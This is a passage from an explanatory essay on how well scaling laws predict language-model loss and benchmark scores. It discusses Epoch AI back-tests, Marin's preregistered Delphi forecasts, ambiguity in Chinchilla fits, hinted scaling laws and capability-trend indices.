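PaLM 2's average was also close to the trend, but it was an even less precise test. Finnveden had only a leaked report of the model's size and data, and could only narrow its equivalent compute to between $3.9\times10^{24}$ and $1.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

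The 2020 essay looks too pessimistic about how much compute near-best scores would require, at least on these four benchmarks. They were almost saturated at roughly 64 times GPT-3's compute, well short of the thousandfold minimum. Four benchmarks can't settle the forecast for all 11 categories, which included much harder tests for language models, such as questions written to fool them. But if ignoring the floor had been the main problem, we would expect the forecast to have been too optimistic.

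### Epoch AI's back-tests

A forecaster can also test a method by hiding the latest results and predicting them. David Owen did this in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), with 36 models from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and data, then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach that loss. Owen then used an S-curve to relate scores to the logarithm of scaled compute. This method accounts for the floor because it is equivalent to modeling scores as a function of the reducible loss, the part above the floor.

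Predictions of average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points on average when extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute. The error grew when predictions extended over a larger increase, and predictions based only on weak models were poor because scores can rise steeply with more compute.

Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. The method still beat both chance and a simple average for each task. Unexpected jumps on different tasks partly cancel in an average, which is one reason to trust forecasts of averages more.

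These back-tests cannot show whether scores follow total or reducible loss. In the made-up example, the two forecasters predicted 84% and 79% at one order of magnitude past the last known point. That 5-point difference is smaller than Owen's average error.

Epoch AI also forecast that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, or human level, at around $6\times10^{25}$ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by $5\times10^{26}$. This is hard to check because later comparisons mostly use BIG-Bench Hard, a smaller set of difficult tasks from the collection. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 70% is attainable on that set for open models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. Their estimate is for the best post-trained models and covers only the smaller set, so it doesn't confirm or refute a forecast about the full collection.

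### Fitting on older models and testing on newer ones

Zhang and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from pretraining compute without using the loss. They sorted models from a public leaderboard into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted an S-curve to the 98th-percentile scores in one period and tested it on the next.

If the curve is right, 98% of the newer models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that figure. The curve was too low for competition mathematics and, in the earliest test, for instruction following.

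| Benchmark | Attainable score at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Above the curve in the earliest test |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% | In line |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | In line |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | Above the curve |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | In line |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | In line |

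The 2-point test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a curve set far too high would have 100% of models below it and miss the 98% target by only 2 points. The test mainly shows that newer models did not rise above the old limit. A constant that ignored compute missed the target by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

Zhang and colleagues also used pinball loss, a stricter measure that depends on both which side of the curve each score falls on and how far away it is. By this measure, the S-curve's error on newer models was about a fifth lower than the constant's. Compute therefore helps predict the best attainable score, though less than the coverage figures alone might suggest.

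A follow-up test covered about 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026. The old curves still mostly held as upper limits except in mathematics, where the limit had risen mainly for models trained with a lot of compute.

In a separate fit, the best score that a 13-billion-parameter model could attain rose from 3% to 94% in competition mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the beginning and end of the data. A forecaster who assumed that models of the same size would always get the same score would have missed most of this improvement.

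Zhang and colleagues offer these curves for turning a training budget into a realistic expectation of scores, and the curves seem useful for that. But the tests across periods covered only levels of compute that both periods shared. They show that the relationship between compute and scores was fairly stable over time, but they don't show whether it continues at higher compute, where the loss would be closer to its floor.

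### Delphi's forecast of its own loss

Retrospective tests let researchers choose a method after seeing which one works. The Marin project avoided this with its Delphi models by publishing its forecast before the largest run. It trained the models with a single recipe, at compute budgets from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The project predicted that model's final loss to within 0.2%, using runs with at most a three-hundredth of its compute.

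*Meta Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of training runs, compares several methods on the seven larger Delphi runs, at $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP. Each method predicts the average loss over Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources.

| Method | Average error (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla fit corrected by TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data | 0.009 |
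| Marin team's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla fit alone | 0.149 |

The Chinchilla fit includes a constant term for the loss floor and still did badly, so including one is not enough to make a forecast accurate. The best method came after the results were known, an advantage Marin lacked because it had committed to its forecast in advance.

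Delphi's success does show that the forecast had about the right curvature. If Delphi's losses followed the original Chinchilla curve, a straight line on log-log axes through the losses at $3\times10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP would predict 1.72 nats at $10^{23}$ FLOP, when the true value would be 1.99. That 14% error would be far larger than the forecast's actual error of 0.2%.

The height of the floor is much harder to infer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four collections of training runs, including Delphi and the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then looked for other values of the formula's five constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the fits' predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run.

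The predictions differed widely. Depending on the collection, the most pessimistic fit required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. The differences are smaller when measured as loss. Near $10^{24}$ FLOP on the original Chinchilla curve, 14 times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.07 nats and 146 times as much lowers it by 0.11. These are about 4% and 6% of the total loss, which is still many times Delphi's error.

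Part of the spread came from the fitting program, which did not always find the best values. On these collections its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better optimisation would narrow the range but not remove the ambiguity. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible, but whose estimates of the compute needed differed by a factor of 75.

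In simulations for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that the usual confidence intervals understated the uncertainty in extending a scaling law to larger amounts of compute.

A large run can still help to locate the floor once its loss is known. The two made-up laws $L_1$ and $L_2$ have floors of 1.8 and 1.7 nats and nearly identical losses over a thousandfold range of compute. At 300 times the top of that range, they predict 1.92 and 1.88 nats. A measurement as precise as Delphi's forecast would easily distinguish them. A third law with another floor and a suitable exponent could still fit both the earlier losses and the new one, but the range of such laws would be narrower. Delphi's recipe is public, so other researchers could add still larger runs to the same curve.

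The team repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team had committed to a forecast loss of 2.252 and that the finished run achieved a lower loss. Although a lower loss is better for the model, the difference is still a forecasting error, and a run can beat a forecast simply because the forecast was pessimistic.

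### From Delphi's loss to its benchmark scores

The Marin Community also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and GSM8K (the school mathematics problems). Delphi models trained with less than about $10^{21}$ FLOP score near chance on these benchmarks, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. The team instead predicted a smoother quantity from compute. For MMLU this was the probability of each answer choice, and for the other two it was the loss on the written solution, in bits per byte. The team then converted that quantity into a score using an S-curve fitted to models from other developers.

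van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested this two-step method on GSM8K, where the largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of the problems. When they fitted both steps to Delphi's smaller models alone, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. Those models hardly ever solve a problem, so they cannot show where the S-curve starts to rise.

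Adding 11 stronger models from other developers fixed the S-curve, but forecasts from small runs were still poor because of errors in the predicted loss. The largest Delphi model is on a steep part of the curve, where a small error in the loss changes the forecast a lot. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.1 bits per byte. For a model that scores 26%, predicting a loss 0.01 too low would raise the forecast to 35%.

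A developer can forecast the loss almost exactly and still be wrong about whether a model will solve a tenth or a third of the problems, so an accurate loss forecast is less useful than it sounds. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that frontier developers also have no stronger models to fit the S-curve to.

Their alternative makes the benchmark easier for small models. In one version, the model sees part of a correct solution before it answers. In another, the solution has some of its words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The researchers vary the strength of the hint, $H$, and fit a single formula to all the results:

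$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\left(F,\; \ell + \frac{A-\ell}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}\right).$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of compute, $F$ is the score of models that are still guessing, and $\ell$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. A stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model, so hinted scores show where a small model is on the curve even if it solves no problems without hints. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

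With the stronger model's help, Delphi runs of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP were enough to predict the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. The hinted method's accuracy depended on averaging several training runs for each budget. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one, its average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

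Across Delphi and families of post-trained models tested on two other benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Ordinary S-curves can be badly wrong when the smaller models score near zero. In one case, a curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of almost 100% for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12%.

The hinted method neither needs nor provides an estimate of the entropy floor. The loss fits in the same study didn't provide one either. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss on written solutions in four families of post-trained models. In three of the families, the constant fell to zero, the lowest value allowed. They took this as a sign that there were too few models to determine the constant.

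Loss is also less informative for comparing models from different families. Arkil Patel used several measures to estimate how a mixed group of models would rank on reasoning benchmarks. Loss had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for a combination of other measures taken from the models' predictions on expert solutions. Delphi's single recipe removes most of the differences that make such comparisons hard.

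### Trends that use no loss

Some forecasters use neither loss nor compute and instead extrapolate a measure of ability over time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, from old ones such as HellaSwag and LAMBADA to much harder ones such as Humanity's Last Exam. Because of this range in difficulty, the index can keep rising after the easier benchmarks saturate, unlike a forecast for a single benchmark.

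METR's task-length measure has no maximum score, so it cannot flatten near a ceiling the way benchmark scores can. The Capabilities Index includes METR's task lengths among its benchmarks, so agreement between the two would not be fully independent evidence.

METR found that task length was doubling every seven months. If the error rate on each step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, greater compute alone cannot explain that pace. Each doubling would take about 88 times more compute, or more than three years at the fourfold annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite. Most of the improvement would then have to come from other sources, such as better data, better algorithms and post-training. The error rate may also fall faster than the reducible loss.

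A steady trend can hide large changes in its causes. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index was growing steadily and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

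That steadiness is consistent with a flattening total loss, if scores follow the reducible loss or if post-training makes up the difference, and equally consistent with a loss still far above its floor. OpenAI's published losses on its own code fell much faster after February 2026, but they do not contradict DeepMind's report because they come from a different company and cover only one kind of text. To connect the two kinds of trend, a developer would have to publish the loss and the capability index for the same series of models.
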